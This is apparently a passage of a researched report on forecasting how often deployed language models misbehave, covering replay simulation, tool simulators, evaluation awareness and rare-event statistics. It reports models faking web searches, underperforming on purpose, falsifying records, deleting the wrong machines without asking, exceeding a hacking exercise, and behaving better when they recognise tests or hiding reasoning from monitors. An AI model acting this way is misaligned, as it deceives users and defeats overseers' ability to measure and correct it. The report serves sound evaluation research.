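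This result doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. A few common behaviours dominate the score, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage. Simulation gained most on tool results but lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of its remaining deficit.

The researchers put more weight on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did for eight of those, but for only three of the other nine. Sorting behaviours this way puts the no-change assumption at a disadvantage, because it selects the cases in which that assumption was badly wrong. It also can't be done before release. But a company deciding whether to release a model cares most about large changes, which the old rates can never predict.

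### When the researchers made the forecasts

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, which are the ones the paper reports. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against. One had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. The other, a copying error, put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse.

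| Version | p, compared with no change | p, compared with Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with the mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release therefore did not clearly beat either alternative. In the final version, simulation gave better rate estimates than Challenging Prompts for six of nine behaviours, with a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers say this result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

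### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a calculation and then behaves as if it had searched for something. This behaviour, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, provided the study's best evidence for auditing replayed conversations and also its worst forecast. According to an OpenAI post quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug had rewarded the model for superficial use of the web tool, and most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in deployment was calculator hacking.

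Calculator hacking began with GPT-5.1, so searching GPT-5's own replies could not have revealed it. But when the researchers had GPT-5.1 answer prefixes from GPT-5's conversations, the behaviour appeared in the new replies, and their automated audit could pick it out. Replaying ordinary requests can therefore expose a fault that nobody had thought to write a test for. The researchers did this after GPT-5.1's release, but the audit would have caught the problem in time if they had run it beforehand. They also note that this is a single example of a fairly common behaviour.

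The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. Instead, it more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Changed conversations or an unrealistic replay

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different contexts to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce how the model behaves in the real product. To separate these errors, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use, then had it answer prefixes from its own real conversations. These prefixes had the right mix of contexts, so any gap between this replay and the real traffic came from the replay environment or from chance. Comparing the new replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, showed the effect of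 the changed mix.

Suppose a behaviour has a real rate of 40 per 100,000. A replay of the new model's own conversations gives 10, and a replay of the old model's conversations gives 20. The replay environment has cut the rate to a quarter, and the old mix of conversations has doubled it. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 20 is off by a factor of only two. A forecast can therefore look fairly good even when the replay is poor.

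In the study, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. They also think that using only the most recent conversations would have reduced the error from the changed mix, because rates drift within a deployment.

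This is encouraging because a company can correct its own software more easily than it can foresee what people will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, and the researchers warn that their results don't show how well the method would work for a model with substantially new abilities.

### How users respond to the new model

A replay stops after one reply, so it misses whatever the user would have done next. Someone who gets a better answer than usual may try a harder question, and someone whose odd theory is warmly received may return with a more elaborate one. The old model also wrote the earlier replies in the prefix. If a new model becomes more flattering over a long conversation because it builds on its own earlier flattery, a replay with 19 restrained replies from the old model may not show it.

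In Li's invented example of users asking for emails, the stronger model succeeded on 72.2% of its second-round requests, most of which were difficult. A company that forecast this figure by replaying the weaker model's second-round requests, which were mostly routine, would have predicted 87.8%. The real failure rate would have been more than double the forecast, even if the replay had reproduced the stronger model's behaviour perfectly.

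The error analysis gives some idea of how much this mattered for GPT-5.4. Switching to prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations, which contain its earlier replies and users' reactions to them, changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. However, the sample came from the second and third weeks after release, and people may take longer to find new uses for a model.

Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns but saw no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. A longer simulation also needs a simulated user, which could introduce errors.

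### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agent sessions are much harder to replay than chats because the result of each tool call can depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be realistic, but the model could cause the damage that the investigators are trying to forecast, such as deleting data or leaking a password.

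The researchers therefore used another language model as a tool simulator. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes the result that the real tool would probably have returned. It can consult the original conversation, so it can return the same result if the agent repeats a command from it. It also has a database of past tool calls, read-only access to network services, and a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can safely run commands.

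They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. A judge model saw two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A weak judge would also produce a figure near 50%. The researchers partly guarded against this by improving the instructions for both the judge and the simulator over eight rounds. Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more relevant check, because two kinds of ending can look equally realistic even if the agent misbehaves more often in one of them. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were reassuringly close to those in real use.

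### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has used deployment simulation in several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI forecast that about 0.056% of the model's replies would break its harassment rules if no other safeguards were in place. It also warned that the method was still experimental and that some of the estimates had significant biases.

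OpenAI never properly checked those forecasts against GPT-5.5's real traffic. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it had since changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison to be feasible. It did use GPT-5.5 to replay that model's own conversations, and the median error from the replay environment was a factor of 1.5. Chance could account for some of the individual errors but not all, so the environment was still distorting some rates.

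OpenAI also made a rougher check of this method for coding agents. In replays of staff tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored staff using the model. In one case, a user told the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it deleted work from three others without asking.

Replaying tasks forecast better behaviour from the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 staff tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A monitoring model checked the replays for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. It flagged 34 of Astra's replays (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

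Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a difference that large, but Astra may have improved by less than that. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, so the monitor may have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks in which either model showed this awareness made little difference, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. However, this removes only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

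### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The rates of misbehaviour in these replies differed from those in real ChatGPT use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

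Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning either. Without it, the average error for behaviours unrelated to harmful content rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the increase was not statistically significant.

A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), added GPT-5 and the older model o3. On WildChat messages, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, even though people had written the messages at least a year before the model existed. But individual forecasts could be far off, with 95% of them falling within a factor of 11 of the actual rate.

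Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for the six behaviours most related to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few enormous misses probably account for that figure, since Sheahan and Carroll also give an average error of only 3.6 for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six. The poor results are unsurprising, because about two thirds of WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

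The same public prompts can be used on any company's models. Sheahan and Carroll collected answers to 10,000 of them from 15 models made by four laboratories, and used GPT-5.4 to flag answers as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic that uses invented conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

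Such close agreement is surprising because most WildChat requests are mundane. Models that fail more often at ordinary tasks may also be more prone to serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on ordinary failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the grader barely changed the models' ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. OpenAI could compare the WildChat rates with private traffic for its own models. It has no such traffic for its competitors' models, so it can't check how well WildChat predicts their behaviour in real use.

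## How benchmark scores and rates in real use differ

A benchmark could contain the same mix of requests as real use and still give the wrong rate for a behaviour. Part of a deployed model's context comes from the user's account, and most benchmarks leave that part out. The model may also recognise the benchmark as a test and behave differently.

### The same questions in 800 accounts

Evaluators usually send benchmark questions one at a time through an API, to a model with no memory of earlier conversations. Most people use products that carry information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT stores facts about its users, and Gemini can draw on a person's search history. To find out how much this matters, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States for *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*.

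Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as restaurants, films and companies. Two were medical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a benchmark of basic moral concepts. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly through the API to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now several generations old.

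Answers from people's own accounts varied more than answers through the API on all nine recommendation prompts. When asked for companies, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time through the API but 35% of the time in people's accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. The API runs measured p(x) for one context containing only the question, while the accounts supplied hundreds of contexts in which the question was the same but the rest differed.

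Varied answers are fine when people ask for a list of companies, since a nurse and an engineer may want different ones, but on a medical question with one right answer, they mean that some are wrong. On one MMLU question, the model gave all four possible answers across people's accounts. But the researchers chose benchmark questions because the API answers to them already varied, so these questions can't show how far accuracy falls across a whole benchmark.

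Testing a whole benchmark in people's own accounts would have cost too much, so Wang and colleagues used simulated users to test a 514-question version of MMLU. They put either an old conversation from WildChat or a short description of a person before each question. Scores varied more across ten simulated users than across ten ordinary runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored consistently lower with simulated users than without them. The variation was comparable to the 3.7 points separating first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. The researchers conclude that personalisation could completely reorder such rankings, though this would require it to affect some models more than others.

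On 23% of the questions in the same study, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with the simulated conversation histories that it hadn't given in ten ordinary runs. This figure needs a baseline, because ten more ordinary runs would also have produced some new answers. For example, an answer with a 5% chance of appearing in any one run has a 24% chance of being absent from the first ten runs and appearing at least once in the next ten. Personalisation therefore can't account for the whole 23%.

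The study also doesn't show how much of the gap came from the users, because ChatGPT and Gemini add their own system prompts, which the API runs lacked. A group of newly created accounts would have helped to separate the two influences. The distinction matters to anyone trying to improve a benchmark, since adding a product's system prompt is far easier than adding its users' histories.

### Recognising a test

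In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told safety researchers that it thought they were testing it. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes one exchange in which it wrote, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Such remarks are easy to count, but they are only one sign of evaluation awareness. A model may be able to identify a test when asked but, while working, never consider whether it is being tested. It may also mention the test in its reasoning without changing what it does.

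Williams and colleagues measured separately whether GPT-5.2 could recognise a test and whether it reasoned about being tested or monitored. To measure recognition, they gave a finished transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. Other copies searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

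| Source of transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
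| SWE-Bench (software engineering) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Two further sets of tests, both private to OpenAI, had detection rates of 98.9% and 99.5%, so keeping a benchmark secret evidently doesn't make it hard to recognize as a test. The detector relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real use mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork, both of which look like tests.

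The detector identified nearly every AIME transcript as a test, but GPT-5.2 hardly ever reasoned about grading while solving the problems. The two have to be measured separately because a high detection rate shows that the transcripts contain clues that they are tests but doesn't show that the model used those clues.

The 26.80% average for scheming tests also depends heavily on the mix of tests. It pools 15 sets, and one of them, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied roughly 97% of the cases. In eight of the sets, the model never mentioned an alignment test.

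Real and replayed conversations had similar rates on all three measures, but this was a favourable test of replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. When a company uses a new model to continue an old model's conversations, the earlier replies are in the old model's style, which could itself be a clue that the conversation is replayed.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) distinguishes metagaming from evaluation awareness. A model might follow an instruction because a monitor could catch it if it didn't, without considering whether it is in a test. It can also guess wrongly about what earns a good grade. For example, it might recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but conclude that the test rewards obedience, and so behave worse than if it hadn't recognised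 the test.

Results for OpenAI's o3 model show how hard it is to infer behaviour from reasoning. On a test of whether the model would falsify records to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in training to 2.7% at release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a test of whether it would deliberately underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The improvement on the first test is also ambiguous, because the model may have started behaving well for good reasons or may only have stopped writing its metagaming down.

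Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research describes one in which covert misbehaviour increased after researchers removed the parts of a model's reasoning that mentioned a test. Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, misbehaviour rose in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognising tests explained some, but not all, of its improvement over those models.

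In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations it takes for tests and 10% of all others. If it recognises 99% of benchmark items as tests, its benchmark rate will be about 1.1%. If it mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use will be about 9.5%. The benchmark would understate the rate in use by a factor of nearly nine, even if its items matched real requests perfectly. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that the model acts on every clue it can recognise.

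### Evaluation awareness in the latest models

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra uses the term "oversight gaming" for metagaming that the model acts on in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI also cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Transformer reports that Astra verbalized much more evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, making its good results harder to interpret.

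The published percentages are difficult to compare. Forkast reports that Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples in Apollo's tests at high reasoning effort, a setting that lets the model reason for longer. Forkast also gives 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but those figures count only explicit statements about an alignment test. Some of the apparent fall from 43% to 16% and rise to 41.1% may come from differences in the definition or the reasoning setting.

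A lower rate of explicit statements about being tested can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 was less likely than Opus 4.5 to say it was being tested. But Anthropic said other analyses suggested that the newer model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*).

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). The summary states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. The two models performed about equally well on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz takes the equal scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as awareness grows. His worry is reasonable, but equal scores can't confirm it. Only a comparison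 of behaviour in real use, or an experiment that suppresses the awareness, could show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is actually worse.

### Observation without a signal

ESM participants can't predict the next signal, but they know they are in a study. A benchmark is more like a laboratory visit, where participants are surrounded by reminders of the experiment. Stored conversations from real use contain no such reminders.

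A model could still behave well because it expects someone to be watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a hypothetical model that works with sensitive data, concludes that nobody is likely to keep a record of its actions, and misbehaves. Random sampling would miss such misbehavior in conversations that a company promises not to keep, such as ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, because they are missing from the sampling frame. The measured rate would come entirely from conversations in which the model expected a record.

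There is little sign of this so far. In samples of OpenAI's traffic, human reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns and 0.01% of internal conversations with the coding agent Codex. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. Reviewers can see only the reasoning a model writes down, so these rates are lower limits.

### What fixed tests do better

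Benchmark answers can be graded more reliably than replies in real use. Every AIME problem has a known answer, so a short program can grade a million attempts without marking a correct answer wrong. When a ChatGPT user asks whether a contract is enforceable, there is no answer key, so a grader has to decide whether the reply was right.

Tests can also measure abilities that people seldom use. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. Few users have a reason to ask for that, and safeguards would stop many of those who did. A random sample might contain no examples, but concluding from this that the model couldn't do it would be a serious mistake.

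Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark, but they can access a company's private usage logs only on the company's terms. A benchmark also gives every model the same items, so differences in scores can't come from differences in requests.

However, using the same items for every model can be unfair to some of them. For one of its tests, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often on this test than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says was to be expected because the prompts were written to defeat earlier models. A separate concern was that Astra had trained against similar attacks. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of training.

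### When the better model looks worse

Behaviour rates from real use are especially easy to misread when the models being compared have different users. Suppose two models have the following invented sycophancy rates.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate on practical tasks | 5% | 4% |
| Sycophancy rate on relationships | 25% | 20% |
| Share of use: tasks / relationships | 95% / 5% | 60% / 40% |
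| Overall rate in use | **6.0%** | **10.4%** |

Model B is less sycophantic in both kinds of conversation but has the higher overall rate, because its users ask about relationships eight times as often as Model A's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Both overall rates correctly describe what users receive, but Model A's users would get less flattery if they switched to B and asked the same questions.

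To compare the models, the investigator can apply the same mix of use to both. If W(g) is the chosen share for group g and p(g) is a model's rate within it, the adjusted rate is

Σ W(g) p(g)

With A's mix, Model A has a rate of 6.0% and Model B 4.8%. With B's mix, the rates are 13.0% and 10.4%. Model B has the lower rate with any mix applied to both models, because its rate is lower in both groups.

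When each model does better on some kinds of use, the choice of mix can decide which model has the lower overall rate. If B's rate on relationships were 30% instead of 20%, B would be the less sycophantic model only if relationships made up less than a sixth of use. Someone choosing a model for a coding service and someone choosing one for a counselling service should then choose different models. A published comparison needs to state its mix and, preferably, give the rate for each group so that readers can apply their own mix.

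Adjusting the mix doesn't add data, so estimates for rare topics remain imprecise. In 1,000 conversations with each model, only 50 of A's would be about relationships, and A's 25% rate would have a standard error of six percentage points. Neither of B's advantages would be statistically significant, but the misleading gap between 6.0% and 10.4% would be highly significant. A significance test can rule out chance as the explanation for a gap, but it can't show that the two models have different users.

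The two models' conversations also have to be similar within each group. If A's users ask how to word a birthday message and B's ask whether to leave a marriage, both count as relationships, so the adjustment treats them as equivalent. Finer groups help, but they contain fewer conversations and will never capture every difference. The surest way to remove such differences is to give both models the same contexts.

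### The same situations on every release

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) proposes doing this routinely. Each of his tests puts a model in a fixed, public situation, such as a conversation with a user who insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and turns contemptuous. He runs the same tests on a panel of models from several companies and adds new models as they come out. The median cost per model was three cents for tests through an API and about two dollars for tests of coding agents, so one person could afford to repeat them on each release.

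Parikh scores the results in one of three ways, depending on how much interpretation they need. If the model must answer yes or no, a program reads the answer. For open-ended replies, a person first reads a sample and writes definitions of the behaviours, and several language models then apply the definitions to every transcript. For coding agents, software records what the agent changed and compares the changes with the agent's report to the user.

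In one test, 38 models faced social pressure over four turns. The oldest third gave in 43% of the time, and models released since mid-2025 gave in 23% of the time. A comparison over such a long period would be nearly impossible with real traffic, because the older models had different users, products and requests. Even when the situations are fixed, release date is correlated with model size and training methods, so the results don't show what caused the improvement.

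Another test shows that a fixed wording can miss sycophancy. In it, 45 models chose between two defensible options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Sometimes the question was neutral, and sometimes it stated a preference and ended in "right?" Older models tended to agree more often with the stated preference than they did when the question was neutral, while newer ones agreed less often, by as much as 32 percentage points. But when Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than they did with the neutral question, by 19.6 points on average.

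Parikh notes that "maybe?" also weakens the claim, so some of the extra agreement may be reasonable. Still, one word can reverse the result of a sycophancy test. How often a model flatters people in real use depends partly on how many of them sound confident rather than tentative. A random sample of conversations would show that proportion, but the test doesn't.

The coding results weakly suggest that the software around a model also affects its behavior. The test included six attempts to get an agent to act on a false claim that the project's own documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash acted on the claim without mentioning the contradiction in three of six attempts when it ran in Google's Gemini CLI, and in all six when it ran in another program, OpenCode. With so few attempts, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

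Fixed situations also become less useful over time. Once they are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, and a better score may then show only that the model was trained on the test. Parikh recommends adding new situations alongside the old ones. Running both sets on the same models for a while would show whether the old set had become easier for reasons unrelated to everyday behaviour. The API tests are also a limited guide to deployed models, because Parikh turned reasoning off wherever he could and the models had no user history.

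### Simulated environments

A fixed script stays the same whatever the model does, but a distressed user should reply differently to a model that calms them than to one that alarms them. A simulated environment can adapt because another model plays the user, or because it imitates the files and tools that an agent works with. Every model starts from the same situation, which then changes with the model's actions. The investigator can also change one detail, such as the user's age, and rerun the whole episode, which is impossible with a real conversation.

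It is hard to make the simulation realistic enough. Anthropic tried to make Petri's invented scenarios more plausible by rewriting them and adding a classifier to check for realism. In tests on ten models, both changes reduced evaluation awareness. Lower evaluation awareness reduces one source of error, but a scenario that doesn't trigger it can still include behavior that real users would never show.

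In the study by Wang and colleagues, simulating users by adding random old conversations to the recommendation prompts produced less varied answers than real accounts did. Adding a description of the user tended to produce the most variety of any simulation, sometimes more than the real accounts. The researchers have published their field data so that others can adjust their simulations to match. An evaluator could do the same with behaviour rates by simulating the use of a deployed model and comparing the results with a random sample of its traffic. If the rates agree across many kinds of conversation, the evaluator has some reason to trust the simulation with a model that nobody has used yet.

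## Why a random sample says little about rare, high-stakes use

A use is high-stakes if a single wrong output could do serious harm, such as when a model answers a question about a drug dose or an agent changes a hospital's records. A random sample of real traffic can easily miss the most important failures in high-stakes use, for any of three reasons. The model may very rarely produce a dangerous output in an ordinary conversation. It may fail fairly often, but only in a kind of conversation that people seldom have. Or it may fail in a situation that has never come up, perhaps because the model has just gained a new tool. A large enough sample would eventually include rare outputs and rare conversations, but no sample of past use can include a situation that hasn't happened yet.

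### Rare outputs in ordinary conversations

Suppose a model gives good cleaning advice, except that once in 10 million conversations it tells someone to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces a poisonous gas. An investigator who finds no such answer in a sample can work out how high the rate might be, but can't conclude that it is zero.

Let p be the true failure rate. If the n conversations in the sample are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

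(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Here is how sample size changes the bound and the chance of catching the bleach answer at least once.

| Conversations sampled | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance of including a 1-in-10-million failure |
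|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 95% |

Williams and colleagues use the same figures to explain that deployment simulation would probably miss a catastrophic failure this rare, even with a million simulated conversations. A sample of this size also can't give the correct rate, because one case would put it at ten times the true rate and no cases would put it at zero.

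A random sample can't reliably compare two models either. If a second model gave the bleach answer once in 2 million conversations, it would be five times as dangerous in this respect. But with a million conversations from each model, there is a 55% chance that neither sample would contain that answer.

These failures still matter because so many people use the models. A service with 100 million conversations a day would give the bleach answer about ten times a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that outputs almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with some regularity in public use. They also note that undesirable outputs are often common in newly trained models, and that later training makes them improbable. Safety training therefore makes the remaining failures harder to measure. Showing that a failure rate is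 below one in a million takes about 3 million conversations without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million.

In practice, the rule of three also gives too low a bound. Conversations from the same user tend to be alike, so a million conversations may give only as much information as a far smaller independent sample. The grader may also miss failures. If it catches a share s of real failures, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so a grader that catches one in five makes the bound five times as high. False alarms could also hide a single real case among hundreds of mistaken flags.

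### OpenAI's detection threshold

Misbehaviour that nobody has defined is harder to look for because no grader exists for it yet. Before examining GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that it would contain no new kind of misalignment at a rate of about 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%) or higher. For their sample of about 700,000, the rule of three gives a bound of 1 in 233,000. Their threshold is nearly seven times as high because they made two allowances.

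They assumed that the audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample, but made no assumption about kinds that appeared less often. They also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any that was as common as the threshold, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each kind. A rate of 1 in 35,000 meets that limit, because a behaviour that common should appear about 20 times in a sample of 700,000 and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

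The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic, as the researchers had predicted. But this result is only as convincing as the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it could detect calculator hacking, which was much more common than the threshold. Even at GPT-5.2's rate of 11 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 77 similar cases, which are much easier to notice than ten. If it took 100 cases to recognise a new behaviour, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 5,500.

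The threshold also doesn't depend on how harmful a behaviour is. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a behaviour just below the threshold could occur more than 2,800 times a day. That might be tolerable if the model is falsely claiming to have searched the web, but not if it is encouraging suicide.

### Ordinary failures in rare conversations

A model can also fail often in a rare kind of conversation. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 is high-stakes. A random sample of a million will contain about 20 of them, and the rest will provide no direct evidence about how the model behaves in high-stakes conversations. If none of the 20 contains a failure, the investigator can rule out only failure rates above roughly 14%, because a model that failed 14% of the time would still have no failures in 20 conversations about 5% of the time.

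| Conversations sampled | High-stakes conversations expected | Upper bound on their failure rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 14% |
| 5 million | 100 | 3% |
| 15 million | 300 | 1% |
| 150 million | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The figure for the whole sample looks much more reassuring. If all million conversations were clean, the overall failure rate would probably be below three in a million. But if one conversation in 50,000 were high-stakes and the model failed in 14% of those, that would also be about three failures per million conversations. Someone about to rely on the model in a high-stakes conversation needs the 14% figure.

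Some high-stakes contexts are common enough for random sampling to work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one Claude conversation in 300, or roughly 5,000 in their sample of 1.5 million. Finding no failures in 5,000 such conversations would put their failure rate below 0.06%, assuming an accurate grader.

High-stakes conversations can be hard to recognise because the stakes depend on what happens afterwards, which the log may not show. A student doing homework and a nurse preparing an injection might both ask a model to convert milligrams to millilitres in the same words. The OpenAI and Anthropic studies of consumer chats also left out business accounts and the API, where many of the most consequential uses probably occur.

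A model can fail often in an unusual setting, as one safety test showed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

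That is a failure rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. Suppose one conversation in a million had a similar set-up and the same failure rate. A random sample of a million conversations would have about an 81% chance of containing no such failure. AISI needed only 43 runs to find the problem because every run was in the setting where it occurred. Those runs don't show how often the setting arises in real use, so they can't be used to estimate an overall rate.

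### Counting the cost of a failure

A behaviour rate gives every failure the same weight, whether it wastes a minute or empties a bank account. To take account of the difference, let c(x) stand for the average cost of a failure in context x. The expected harm per conversation is then

H = Σₓ P(x) p(x) c(x)

This is the formula for the rate in real use with one more factor. A context that makes up a tiny share of use can account for most of the total if its failures are severe enough.

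In this invented example, a company replaces its model with one that fails half as often on ordinary requests but four times as often on high-stakes ones. The figures are for a million conversations with each model.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 999,980 ordinary conversations | 20,000 (2%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Failures in 20 high-stakes conversations | 1 (5%) | 4 (20%) |
| Overall failure rate | **2.0%** | **1.0%** |
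| Cost of ordinary failures, at $1 each | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of high-stakes failures, at $100,000 each | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Total cost | **$120,000** | **$410,000** |

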